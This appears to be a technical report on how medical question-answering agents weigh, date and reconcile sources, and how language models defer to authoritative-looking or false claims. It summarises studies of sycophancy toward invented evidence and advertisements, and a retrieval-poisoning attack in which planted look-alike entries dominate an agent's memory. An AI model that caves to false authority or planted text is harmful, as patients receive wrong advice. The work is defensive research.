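|---|---|---|
| Compatible, with different details | 89,822 | 57.3% |
| Same recommendation | 35,910 | 22.9% |
| Substantially different recommendations | 31,057 | 19.8% |
| Directly opposed | 87 | 0.06% |

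About one pair in five disagreed in a way that could change what a patient does, but hardly any contradicted each other outright. Software that looks only for a "yes" against a "no" would therefore miss almost every disagreement. Most disagreements were about timing, thresholds or frequency, such as how often to have blood tests. The most common topic was how long to wait before pregnancy.

The handbooks disagreed much more on some questions than on others. In 97 pairs, both handbooks gave an answer on dental care after a heart transplant, and the answers differed substantially in 52 of those pairs.

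These figures are fairly uncertain. The same model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the answers and judged them, and some differences may come from the model's errors in reading. Two people checked 200 pairs and agreed with each other on 146, and the model matched them on 87.7% of those. It was least reliable at telling a substantial difference from a compatible one, the distinction that matters most here. When the researchers had it choose the label before explaining, it found 45 substantial or direct conflicts in the sample instead of 80.

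Some differences are legitimate, because many pairs compared handbooks for different organs, and a lung patient may need different tests from a kidney patient. Handbooks from different centers gave the same or compatible advice in 84% of answered comparisons when they covered the same organ, and in 78% when they covered different organs. An agent that drops the name of the organ or hospital from a passage can create a conflict that was not in the original documents.

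Even when both sides reach the model, it may not notice that they conflict. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, tested several models on pairs of recommendations from 12 Chinese guidelines about one class of diabetes drugs. The models found only 8–18% of the conflicts. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.298. (F1 combines the share of conflicts found with the share of flags that were right, and 1 is perfect.)

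Xie and Du's own method scored 0.861. It uses a language model to turn each recommendation into a logical rule, then a solver to check whether one patient could fit two rules that give opposite advice. They built the test from their method's output, which experts then corrected, so the test may contain few conflicts that the method would miss. The comparison therefore probably overstates the method's advantage, though the gap is large.

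In their results, only 37 pairs of rules gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients, while 2,442 pairs clashed only for patients who met two sets of conditions at once. For example, if a patient has both chronic kidney disease and low blood pressure, one rule may recommend a drug to protect the kidneys while another advises against it because it could lower blood pressure further. Neither guideline is wrong about its own disease, so an agent would have to know about both conditions to notice the conflict.

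### A register of known conflicts

Chen's agent, ARCagent, does not rely on the model to notice a conflict. It answers questions about ME/CFS from ten sources and has a register of four disputes, namely graded exercise, CBT, the diagnostic criteria and the name of the illness. It works as follows:

1. Software compares the question with a list of trigger phrases for each dispute. "Can I exercise with ME/CFS?" triggers the one about graded exercise.
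2. If a phrase matches, the software ranks passages marked as part of the dispute higher, and looks up the position of each source it has retrieved.
3. If the positions differ, it adds an instruction to the prompt to report both sides and name them. If they agree, it adds a note that they agree.
4. If no phrase matches, it ranks the disputed passages lower.

Chen tested the agent on 1,200 questions, some of which concerned conflicts between guidelines. The scores show the percentage of expected points that each answer covered, as judged by a small language model:

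| System | Conflict questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 alone | 87.6 | 91.1 |
| Grok-4.20 with ordinary retrieval | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| Grok-4.20 with the full system, including the register | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 90.4 | 89.7 |

Ordinary retrieval made the model slightly worse on conflict questions, even though all ten sources were relevant and included the conflicting ones. Good sources are evidently not enough if the agent picks passages only by how well they match the question.

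It is less clear how much the register itself helped. The full system beat ordinary retrieval by 6.3 points on conflict questions and by 6.0 points overall, so most of the gain may come from other improvements to its search. Three medical graduate students rated a sample of 50 answers and scored the full system slightly lower than Grok alone (93.6 against 94.1), though the sample was small and covered all kinds of questions.

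In one of Chen's examples, Grok was asked whether doctors still recommend graded exercise. On its own, it correctly answered that they do not, and cited NICE. With the register, the full system gave the same advice and added that the German institute had read the PACE trial differently. Chen's discussion says Grok's answer without the register treated the therapy as established, but that does not match the answer printed in the paper.

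The fourth step is risky because it hides disagreement whenever the trigger phrases miss a relevant question. A patient who asks "What could help me get my strength back?" may be asking about graded exercise without using any of the listed words. The system would then push the disputed passages down and could present one side as settled. Chen found no false alarms on questions about undisputed subjects such as sleep, but a false alarm is less dangerous here than a missed dispute. Leaving the ranking alone when nothing matches would be safer, though the results would include some irrelevant passages.

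A register also covers only the disputes someone has entered. Four entries may be enough for one illness, but a general medical agent would need many more, and some would change often. The entry for the US vaccine schedule would have needed several revisions in 2026. Software like Xie and Du's could suggest new entries for a person to check.

### Rules for choosing a side

An agent that has found a conflict needs some rule for what to do next. The five obvious rules give quite different results in the cases above:

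| Rule | CDC autism page | US vaccine schedules | ME/CFS | Travel after a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction: follow the body responsible for the user | the CDC, which is wrong | the CDC on federal policy, unclear on medical advice | NICE in England, IQWiG in Germany | the patient's own hospital |
| Recency: follow the newest document | the CDC, which is wrong | whichever body revised its schedule last | IQWiG, though it judged the same trial | the newest handbook, perhaps from another hospital |
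| Evidence grade: follow the stronger evidence | no link | limited help, since values also differ | no answer, because they dispute the grade | limited help, unless the handbooks cite evidence |
| Majority: follow most sources | no link, if the list has enough other medical bodies | depends on who is on the list | against graded exercise | the most common waiting time |
| Show both | makes a weak claim look respectable | useful | useful | confusing, unless the answer names the patient's hospital |

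Choosing an authority by jurisdiction works well for questions about local practice. A transplant patient should normally follow the team that did the operation and knows the case, and Li and colleagues suggest limiting retrieval to that program's guidance for questions likely to produce disagreement. The rule makes no sense for questions of fact, such as whether vaccines cause autism, because the answer doesn't vary by country.

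Recency, as noted earlier, helps mainly with versions from the same body. The autism page shows that it can fail even there.

The evidence rating is the best guide to questions of fact. Many guideline panels rate the certainty of their evidence, for example from high to very low. If an authority's claim is in doubt, the agent should take the rating from an independent review. This rule can't resolve a dispute like the one over PACE, where the rating is itself disputed, and it is little help in weighing a small benefit against a rare harm.

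Showing both sides is honest when the evidence is unsettled or the disagreement is about values, but it can mislead when one side has much better evidence. Giving one sentence to the CDC's view on vaccines and autism and one to the academy's would suggest that the question is open. The agent should answer that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, then mention that the CDC's page has contradicted this since November 2025, because the parent may well come across the page.

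For the parent who asked about vaccines at twelve months, the agent could start with the vaccines on both schedules. It could then list any that only the academy recommends, give the current legal status of the federal schedule with a date, and suggest asking the child's doctor about the difference. This answer is longer than a list taken from one schedule without saying so, but the parent can act on it, and it doesn't hide a choice the parent might want to make.

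Before applying any of these rules, the agent should check that the sources really disagree, since they may describe different patients, organs or years. In the transplant audit, some apparent conflicts would presumably disappear once the agent restored that context.

### Why agreement can mislead

Another problem with majority voting is that sources often share errors. For example, several reviews and guidelines relied on the same retracted trials.

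A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, they are identical. The average of the estimates then has this variance:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

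The average of *m* independent sources would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent sources that the group is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five sources with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, independent sources, so the other four add little to the first.

| Sources | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
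|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If the correlation between sources is *r*, the effective number of independent sources can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.8 that limit is 1.25, so a hundred such sources give the agent less evidence than two independent ones.

The effect on confidence can be large. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the agent starts out undecided. Every independent source that answers "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by four. Five of them give odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. If the five are worth only 1.2 sources, the odds are about 5 to 1, or 84%. (The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes.)

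Health authorities tend to make correlated claims because they read the same trials, appoint some of the same experts and often cite each other's guidelines. An allowlist can increase this correlation by selecting institutions that resemble each other. Agencies under one government are an extreme case. If HHS, the CDC and the White House all made the same claim about vaccines in 2026, an agent should have counted them as roughly one source, since the same few people could decide what all three published.

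The studies of vaccines and autism are much closer to independent, because different teams carried them out in several countries. They may still share some weaknesses. The CDC objects that the MMR studies are all observational, meaning that researchers didn't randomly assign children to get the vaccine, and that is a reason to assume some correlation. But even with an illustrative *r* of 0.2, 40 studies would count as about 4.5 independent ones, and many of them are very large.

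The formula is hard to use mainly because nobody knows *r*. In principle, a developer could estimate it from how often two authorities have been wrong about the same questions, but no good record of this exists. Comparing their reference lists is easier. If two guidelines cite nearly all the same trials, the agent should treat them as close to one source on whether a treatment works. They may still count as two sources on whether to recommend it, because authorities can draw different conclusions from the same trial, as NICE and IQWiG did.

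## How language models treat sources that look authoritative

An allowlist controls which pages an agent can read, but the language model still has to judge their claims. A careful model could catch some errors by itself, such as an implausible dose or a disease with a nonsensical name like bixonimania. But if the model examines claims less closely when a respected organization seems to back them, an allowlist could reduce that scrutiny even as it filters out bad pages.

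Researchers have mostly studied how language models respond to apparent authority by putting a false claim in a prompt and changing who appears to make it. These experiments measure how models react to signs of authority, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of an actual allowlist.

### Wrong answers from a "verified source"

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on trivia questions with and without a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". With the note, seven of the models gave wrong answers to 45–88% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it.

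The effect depended on how authoritative the note sounded. In the five models with public weights, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified source" wording changed the most. A factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9% of answers, so the extra text alone did not cause the effect.

In most of the models, the note also had more influence than an imaginary user who claimed to be an expert. But the user was only "pretty sure" of the answer, which is weaker than the note's "verified". *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), an audit of four models, has a similar problem because its student "guessed" the wrong answer while the other sources "chose" it. The effects of such differences in wording can be mistaken for effects of the source's identity.

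Kumar and Chopra have better evidence from inside the models, where they identified one pattern of activity associated with a source's endorsement and another associated with a user's. In three models, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64–78 percentage points, whereas removing the user pattern reduced it by at most 11. Training a model to defer less to users may therefore do little to make it more careful with sources. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models could still learn from correct sources.

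### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested 20 models on false medical claims in three kinds of text, and published the results in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, but almost 47% of those in hospital discharge notes and only 9% of those in Reddit posts.

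Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of the real medical notes. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models failed to flag a note advising patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk. The models missed errors even though the basic prompt asked them to look for incorrect information.

This is only weak evidence that an official format makes models more likely to accept false claims, because each kind of text contained different claims. The Reddit posts contained common health myths, including one about rectal garlic, and the models' training data probably included debunkings of many of them. Advice to drink cold milk is much less conspicuous, especially in a long discharge note that is otherwise correct. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the third kind of text, short clinical cases written by physicians, according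 to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary on HealthManagement.org. This suggests that format alone doesn't explain the difference. A fairer test would put the same false sentence in a discharge note and in a Reddit post.

Omar's team kept the claims the same while varying the prompt. Adding an endorsement from a "senior clinician" made models more likely to accept a false claim, but most other kinds of persuasion did not. An appeal to popularity reduced acceptance from about a third to about an eighth.

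Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o did best, but it is now an old model, so current ones may well do better. Models tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones, according to a Lancet commentary excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

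### Invented articles and guidelines

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested whether invented evidence makes a model more likely to give in to a user's false medical claim, a tendency called sycophancy. For each of 500 questions with answers from US National Institutes of Health websites, a model wrote a plausible false claim and a physician checked it. The user in the prompt either gave no support for the claim, cited a made-up journal article, or cited guidelines from a made-up organization.

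In half of the trials, the claim came with the original question. In the others, the user raised it only after the model had answered correctly. Across five models and 1.2 million trials, the invented evidence had opposite effects in the two settings:

| Support for the false claim | Model gave in, claim in the first question | Model gave in, claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
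| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Invented authority changed the answers by only a few percentage points on average, but the effect differed widely between models. When the user challenged an earlier answer, an invented article lowered Mistral-Small's rate from 14.8% to 4.6% but raised Qwen2.5's from 7.9% to 12.6%.

An agent usually reads its sources before it answers, so the setting where the invented guidelines come with the question is closer to ordinary retrieval. In that setting, the guidelines raised the rate by about half. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model examines evidence less closely when it has to answer the question at the same time. In the two models whose reasoning they analyzed, evaluating the user's claim took up 18% of the reasoning when invented evidence came with the question and 24% when it came later. In one case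 where the evidence came with the question, the model did not identify a citation as fake, and it made up an author and a method for it. This explanation is tentative because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

A user's claimed profession had a more consistent effect than a citation. When users challenged an earlier answer, the odds that the model changed it to agree with them were 2.6 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians as for laypeople.

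Ping and colleagues also put the correct answer in the prompt in half of the trials, as if the agent had retrieved the right page. This lowered the rate from 3.7% to 1.3% when the claim came with the question, but only from 7.8% to 6.3% when the claim came later, so a model can still depart from a good source that is in its prompt.

### Impossible statistics that models can recognize

The most direct evidence on scrutiny comes from Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, who tested whether models use an ability they have already shown. Their false claims contained statistics that could not be right. In one, a study of 2,400 customers reported that 75% had stayed with a company, with a 95% interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. For a sample of that size, the standard error is:

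√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The interval should therefore be about 3.5 points wide, but the reported one was only 0.06 points wide. When six models reviewed this claim on its own, each spotted the flaw at least 95% of the time.

Pradhan and Goley then put the same kind of claim into a workplace message thread where four sources disagreed, and asked models for an overall estimate. The five models whose reasoning they could read questioned the impossible interval in only 12–29% of trials, and often relied on the source anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one such interval suspicious in its reasoning, but still estimated 52–55%, which was close to the suspicious source's 49% and far from the other sources' figure of about 82%.

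They measured each source's influence on a scale where 0 means that the model followed the other sources and 1 means that it adopted this source's figure:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's figure − average of the others)

Sonnet's answer scores about 0.86. Across all the models and subjects, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of a study's methods increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

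Telling the models to think critically made no meaningful difference. Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical checks to make:

| Model | Influence of impossible statistics, no checklist | Influence of valid statistics, no checklist | Influence of impossible statistics, with checklist | Influence of valid statistics, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
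| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper describes the result as blanket skepticism, because every model that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. That seems too pessimistic, since the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost hardly any trust in the valid ones. But a developer could not normally write such a checklist, because doing so requires knowing in advance what will be wrong.

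This experiment shows that models check numbers less when they have to combine several sources, as research agents routinely do. The cue that mattered most was a plausible account of the study's methods, so the experiment does not show that a respected name causes the lapse. Kumar and Chopra showed that a claim of verification changes models' answers, but they did not measure how closely the models had examined the claim. Together, the two results make it plausible that models scrutinize listed sources less, but they do not prove it.

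### Reliability labels

A developer could tell the model how reliable each source is. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* with two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, then added a wrong answer from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

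That is the right direction, and following a source labelled 90% can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the source's answer 5%. If the source is right with probability *p* and its errors are spread evenly over the other nine options, the odds in favor of the source's answer become:

(0.05 / 0.80) × 9*p* / (1 − *p*)

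This gives odds of 0.14 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 0.56 at 50%, and 5.1 at 90%. The model should keep its answer at 20% and 50% and switch at 90%. A source accurately labeled as 90% reliable will still mislead the model one time in ten.

Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive to the models. Most were influenced nearly as much when a user said that a tool had returned the answer, so they were probably responding more to the idea that the answer had been looked up than to receiving it directly from a tool. An agent with an allowlist gets all its evidence through a lookup tool.

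Another test included questions that the models had got wrong, with a source giving the correct answer. Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestions of credible sources 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%. Neither rate is good evidence of judgment, because half of the suggestions were right, and a model would have scored 50% by either following or ignoring all of them. Prompts meant to make the models resist users' false claims also made them less likely to accept credible sources, though the prompts mentioned only users.

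Shapira and colleagues did not test a source whose label was false, but a false label could make a model less accurate. A model that is right 80% of the time by itself would fall to 60% accuracy if it always followed a source that was labelled 90% accurate but was right only 60% of the time. An allowlist works like a crude label with one value for a whole site, so it gives the CDC's page on autism and vaccines the same standing as the agency's other pages.

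### Labelled advertisements

A label can also warn that a source has an interest in the answer. In November 2026, Omar's team published a second study in The Lancet Digital Health, on drug advertising. The team gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with or without a real, clearly labelled advertisement just before the case (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it.

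The differences between companies were large. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models, increases of 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, and no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models tested. The study tested 12 models, all of them versions from February 2026.

The advertisements mostly shifted the models' choices among acceptable treatments and did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs. The influence is therefore harder to notice, because a doctor who checks the answer against a guideline would find nothing wrong. In a sample of free-text answers, the models mentioned the advertisement 29.9% of the time. When the models chose the advertised drug, they repeated about half of its selling points.

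Language models are evidently still influenced by a source when a label says it is selling something. The label may reduce that influence, but the main comparison was between a labelled advertisement and no advertisement, so it doesn't measure the reduction. A neutral paragraph about the same drug might also have made the models choose the drug more often. An allowlist system should remove advertisements from listed pages before the model reads them, since a reputable medical site may well carry some.

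### Could lower scrutiny cancel the benefit of a list?

The share of an agent's pages that mislead it is roughly the share that are wrong multiplied by the chance that the model accepts a wrong claim. In the invented example used earlier, 11.1% of pages on the open web were wrong, against 2% on listed sites. The table combines those figures with the acceptance rates from the Mount Sinai study of false medical claims:

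| | Pages that are wrong | Pages that mislead a model that accepts 32% of wrong claims everywhere | Pages that mislead a model that accepts 9% on the open web and 47% on listed sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | 11.1% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Listed sites only | 2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

If the model is equally careful with listed and unlisted sites, the list cuts the number of misleading pages by more than 80%. If it treats listed sites the way it treats discharge notes, and the open web the way it treats Reddit, nearly all of that benefit disappears. The second case is probably too pessimistic, because the false claims in the notes were harder to spot and much of the open web looks more convincing than a Reddit post.

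None of these experiments restricted an agent to a real allowlist. Masanneck and colleagues did so in the neurology test described earlier, and accuracy rose, but their two listed sites contained few errors for the models to miss. A direct test would put the same flawed page at a listed address and an unlisted one, then count how often the model detects the flaw at each address.

Such a test should also vary whether the prompt mentions the list. A filter in code works even if the prompt doesn't mention it, although the model may still recognize an address such as cdc.gov. Telling the model that all results come from trusted sources adds no filtering, and it gives every page an endorsement much like the one that misled seven of the eight models Kumar and Chopra tested.

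## Combining checks on source, status, date and agreement

An allowlist determines only which addresses an agent may open. The agent still has to find out who wrote the text there, whether it is in force and whether anyone else supports it. Dehghantanha argues that no single safeguard for agents is reliable against the worst inputs, so developers need several layers. For evidence, a sensible order is:

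1. **Control.** Confirm that the listed organization controls the page, and separate its own text from anything visitors wrote.
2. **Identity.** Record the exact document, including its authors, edition and DOI.
3. **Status.** Look up whether anyone has retracted, corrected or withdrawn it.
4. **Date.** Look for a later edition, and for newer evidence if there is none.
5. **Agreement.** Look for a second source that does not rely on the same data.
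6. **Decision.** Choose what to do with the document.

Doing the checks in this order saves work. A page that fails step 1 needs no further checks, and the agent can't do steps 3 and 4 until it knows which document it has. Step 5 comes late because it usually takes the most searching and reading.

Step 6 has five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Admit | The document passes every check |
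| Admit with a warning | A check gives no clear result, or the evidence is weak |
| Replace with a newer version | The same body has a later edition that covers the question |
| Show both sides | Current sources disagree and the evidence doesn't settle it |
| Decline to answer | No remaining document answers the question |

Some medical systems already use individual outcomes from this list. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) proposes presenting less reliable evidence as supplementary. *ClinicBot* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers from one diabetes guideline and declines if the relevant section has too little evidence. When sources conflict, the model's confidence is a poor basis for deciding whether to decline. In tests of six open models, *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) found that a score that accounted for the conflict was better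 at identifying questions that were safe to answer.

### One question through every step

Suppose a patient whose rectal tumor has disappeared after initial treatment asks an agent whether surgery is still necessary. The agent may search PubMed Central and find the 2021 Spanish guideline described earlier, which reserved "watch and wait" for clinical trials and a few selected patients. The two Spanish guidelines in this example are real, but the other search results are invented.

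1. **Control.** The address belongs to the US National Library of Medicine, which hosts the article but did not write it. The agent records the Spanish cancer societies as the authors.
2. **Identity.** It notes the DOI, the 2021 edition and the patients covered.
3. **Status.** It finds no retraction notice for the guideline or for the studies behind this recommendation. One study has no identifier, so the agent records its status as unknown.
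4. **Date.** It finds the group's 2025 edition, which recommends presenting watch and wait to these patients as an option. The agent switches to that edition and repeats steps 1 to 3 on it.
5. **Agreement.** It finds a guideline from another country that gives the same advice but cites mostly the same studies, so it adds little new evidence.
6. **Decision.** It replaces the 2021 guideline with the 2025 one, gives the date, and says that watch and wait is an option to discuss with the treating team.

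If the foreign guideline had recommended surgery for everyone, the agent should have shown both recommendations. If there had been a large new trial but no 2025 edition, it should have given the 2021 advice with a warning about the trial. If the patient had had a cancer that no listed guideline covered, it should have declined to answer.

The agent also has to give the model the result of step 4 in a usable form. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models the same old evidence but dated the question either before or after the evidence stopped applying. The dates alone changed the models' answers only slightly. The largest Qwen model they tested switched correctly in all 50 cases when the prompt included the date the evidence stopped applying. A label such as "replaced in 2025" is therefore much more useful than "published in 2021".

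Another reason to leave out the old text is that an outdated document can make a model abandon a correct answer. In the same study, one such document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct medical answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. With a prompt to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

### How the faults add up

Nobody has measured how common each kind of fault is on a real allowlist, so the rates below are invented. If the faults are independent, the share of admitted documents with at least one is:

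1 − (0.999 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 25%

| Fault | Share of admitted documents (invented) | Share still faulty if this fault disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked page | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Poisoned text | 0.5% | 24.8% |
| Retracted | 1% | 24.5% |
| Disputed | 5% | 21.3% |
| Outdated | 20% | 6.5% |

Outdated documents account for most of the total. Cutting them from 20% to 5% would reduce the share with a fault to about 11%, while removing all poisoning would leave it near 25%. On these numbers, a developer with limited time should build the version check first.

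Real faults are probably not independent, since journals have had more time to retract trials that an old guideline relies on. This makes little difference here, because the total would be 20% if all the other faults fell on outdated documents and 26.6% if no document had two faults.

A faulty document does not necessarily give a wrong answer. If 20% of guidelines are outdated, and outdated guidelines are still right on four points out of five, as in the cardiology study described earlier, then about 4% of the advice would be wrong. A poisoned page is much more likely to be wrong on the question the agent asks, because someone wrote it to give a wrong answer to that question.

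### Why averages understate attacks

The table assumes poisoned pages turn up at random, which makes poisoning look negligible. But an attacker chooses the question and writes the page to match it.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured the difference on an agent that answers questions from a store of past conversations. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short false exchanges that reused the question's wording. These made up 1.2% of the store. The agent retrieved 15 of about 250 items per question, so if the planted items had been no more likely to be retrieved than the others, at least one would have reached it about 17% of the time. Instead, a planted item ranked first for every question, and the agent typically retrieved all three. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

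A filter that checked new content before storing it stopped none of the 360 planted items, although it caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test. Hidden instructions are easier to detect because they have a recognizable form, whereas a false statement about a dose looks just like a true one.

Ranking less trusted sources lower is an obvious alternative to excluding them, but it is hard to get right. Karunanidhi's system added a weighted trust score to a weighted score for similarity to the question. A trusted item stays ahead only while the attacker's lead in similarity is less than:

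(trust weight × difference in trust) / similarity weight

With the original weights, this limit was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60, or 0.175. The planted items led by 0.32, so the defense had no measurable effect. Changing the weights raised the limit to 0.54, and accuracy under attack recovered to 47.5%. But in a test where the correct evidence came from an untrusted channel, the new weights kept the agent from finding any of it, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this.

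Strict controls can also make an agent fail at ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking. In the tests on bank transfers and bookings described earlier, Wang and colleagues compared their software with a stricter system called CaMeL. CaMeL cut successful attacks to under 1%, compared with 9% for their software, but completed only 44% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83%.

### Systems that combine several checks

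Three recent systems each cover part of the sequence. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers cancer questions from 57 guideline documents by the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). After the model writes an answer, separate checks compare each claim with the retrieved text, open the cited page to confirm the claim is there, and look for a more recent version. The version checker can call a claim outdated only if it quotes the newer passage that replaces the claim, which keeps the checker from relying on the model's memory of past guidelines.

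They tested it on 315 questions, using reference answers that clinicians had reviewed. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged fully correct on two kinds of question. The best alternative is either the same model without retrieval or one of three simpler retrieval methods.

| Model | Reasoning: SentryLine | Reasoning: best alternative | Old versus current advice: SentryLine | Old versus current advice: best alternative |
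|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.5% | 16.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1% | 51.0% | 50.9% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 35.4% | 59.3% | 56.5% |

SentryLine did much better on reasoning, which Kumar and colleagues cite as evidence that detecting guideline changes helps. But the questions that contrast an outdated standard with the current one seem a more direct test of this, and on those, scores rose only slightly for two models and fell for the third. ASCO's own assistant, which is already in use, got only 13.3% of those questions fully correct. Kumar and colleagues attribute the assistant's low scores partly to its cautious design. SentryLine does not check sources outside ASCO, so it could not detect ASCO's own mistakes.

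*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) focuses on agreement. Its system answers each question three times, once from the model's memory, once from a fixed medical collection and once from the web. It rates web sources as high, medium or low quality by authority, recency and type. If the answers from memory and the collection agree, a web source can override them only if it is credible and addresses the disagreement directly. If the conflict remains, the system searches again.

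With the model o3-mini, CLEAR got 88.3% of questions right across three multiple-choice tests, compared with 87.5% from memory alone and 83.2% from web search alone. The gains were much larger with a small Qwen model. But on HealthBench, which tests realistic health conversations, CLEAR lowered o3-mini's score from 0.33 to 0.24, so extra evidence can make answers worse.

With the Qwen model, the additional search ran on 123 of 2,428 questions and led to a revised answer on 12 of them. Overall accuracy was 0.91 percentage points higher with this search than without it, which is equivalent to about 22 more correct answers. Since the search revised only 12 answers, some of the gain probably came from something else, such as random variation between runs. CLEAR needs at least five model calls per question, compared with one for a direct answer.

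*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest cost figures. The system compares every pair among five retrieved documents. It resolves factual conflicts by scoring the sources on authority, recency and three other criteria, resolves conflicts over time by preferring the newest source, and shows all views when opinions differ. Having a language model examine every pair cost 6.8 cents per question and detected conflicts with 95.1% accuracy. Letting a small classifier handle the easy pairs cut the cost to 2.6 cents and the delay by nearly two thirds, but accuracy fell to 90.8%.

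None of the three systems looks up retractions or checks for hijacked pages, and none of the tests used a live allowlist. The effectiveness and total cost of the full sequence are therefore unknown.

### Auditing a list

A developer can test the whole sequence by planting documents with known faults. They should go into a private copy of the search results, so that nothing false ends up on the live web. A basic test set would include:

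| Planted document | Correct outcome | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted trial | Dropped, or described as retracted | Fault admitted |
| Old edition of a guideline | Replaced | Fault admitted |
| False page on a listed domain | Rejected | Fault admitted |
| Two current guidelines that disagree | Both shown | Missing warning |
| Old guideline that is still current and sound | Admitted | Good document lost |

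The last row is essential because a system that rejects everything would get the first three right. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) shows why an audit should count both bad documents accepted and good documents rejected. Three open models without internet access missed more than 80% of 161 retracted articles but raised only 55 false alarms on 34,070 sound ones. They would have scored excellently in an audit that counted only good documents rejected.

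The tester also has to confirm that the agent found the planted document, since an agent that never saw a retracted paper has not passed the test. In their study of AI tools, Labenbacher and colleagues included a control group of sound papers to estimate how well the tools could find papers from keywords.

Real revisions make good test material. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) recommends comparing successive versions and regional editions of medical guidance. Ahmed and colleagues have compiled 317 verified reversals, 87 of them medical, each with the old and new answers. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a test that plants contradictions in software manuals. Its designers removed changelogs and notices about discontinued features, because these disagree with the rest of a manual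 by design. A guideline's list of changes would need to be removed before testing for the same reason.

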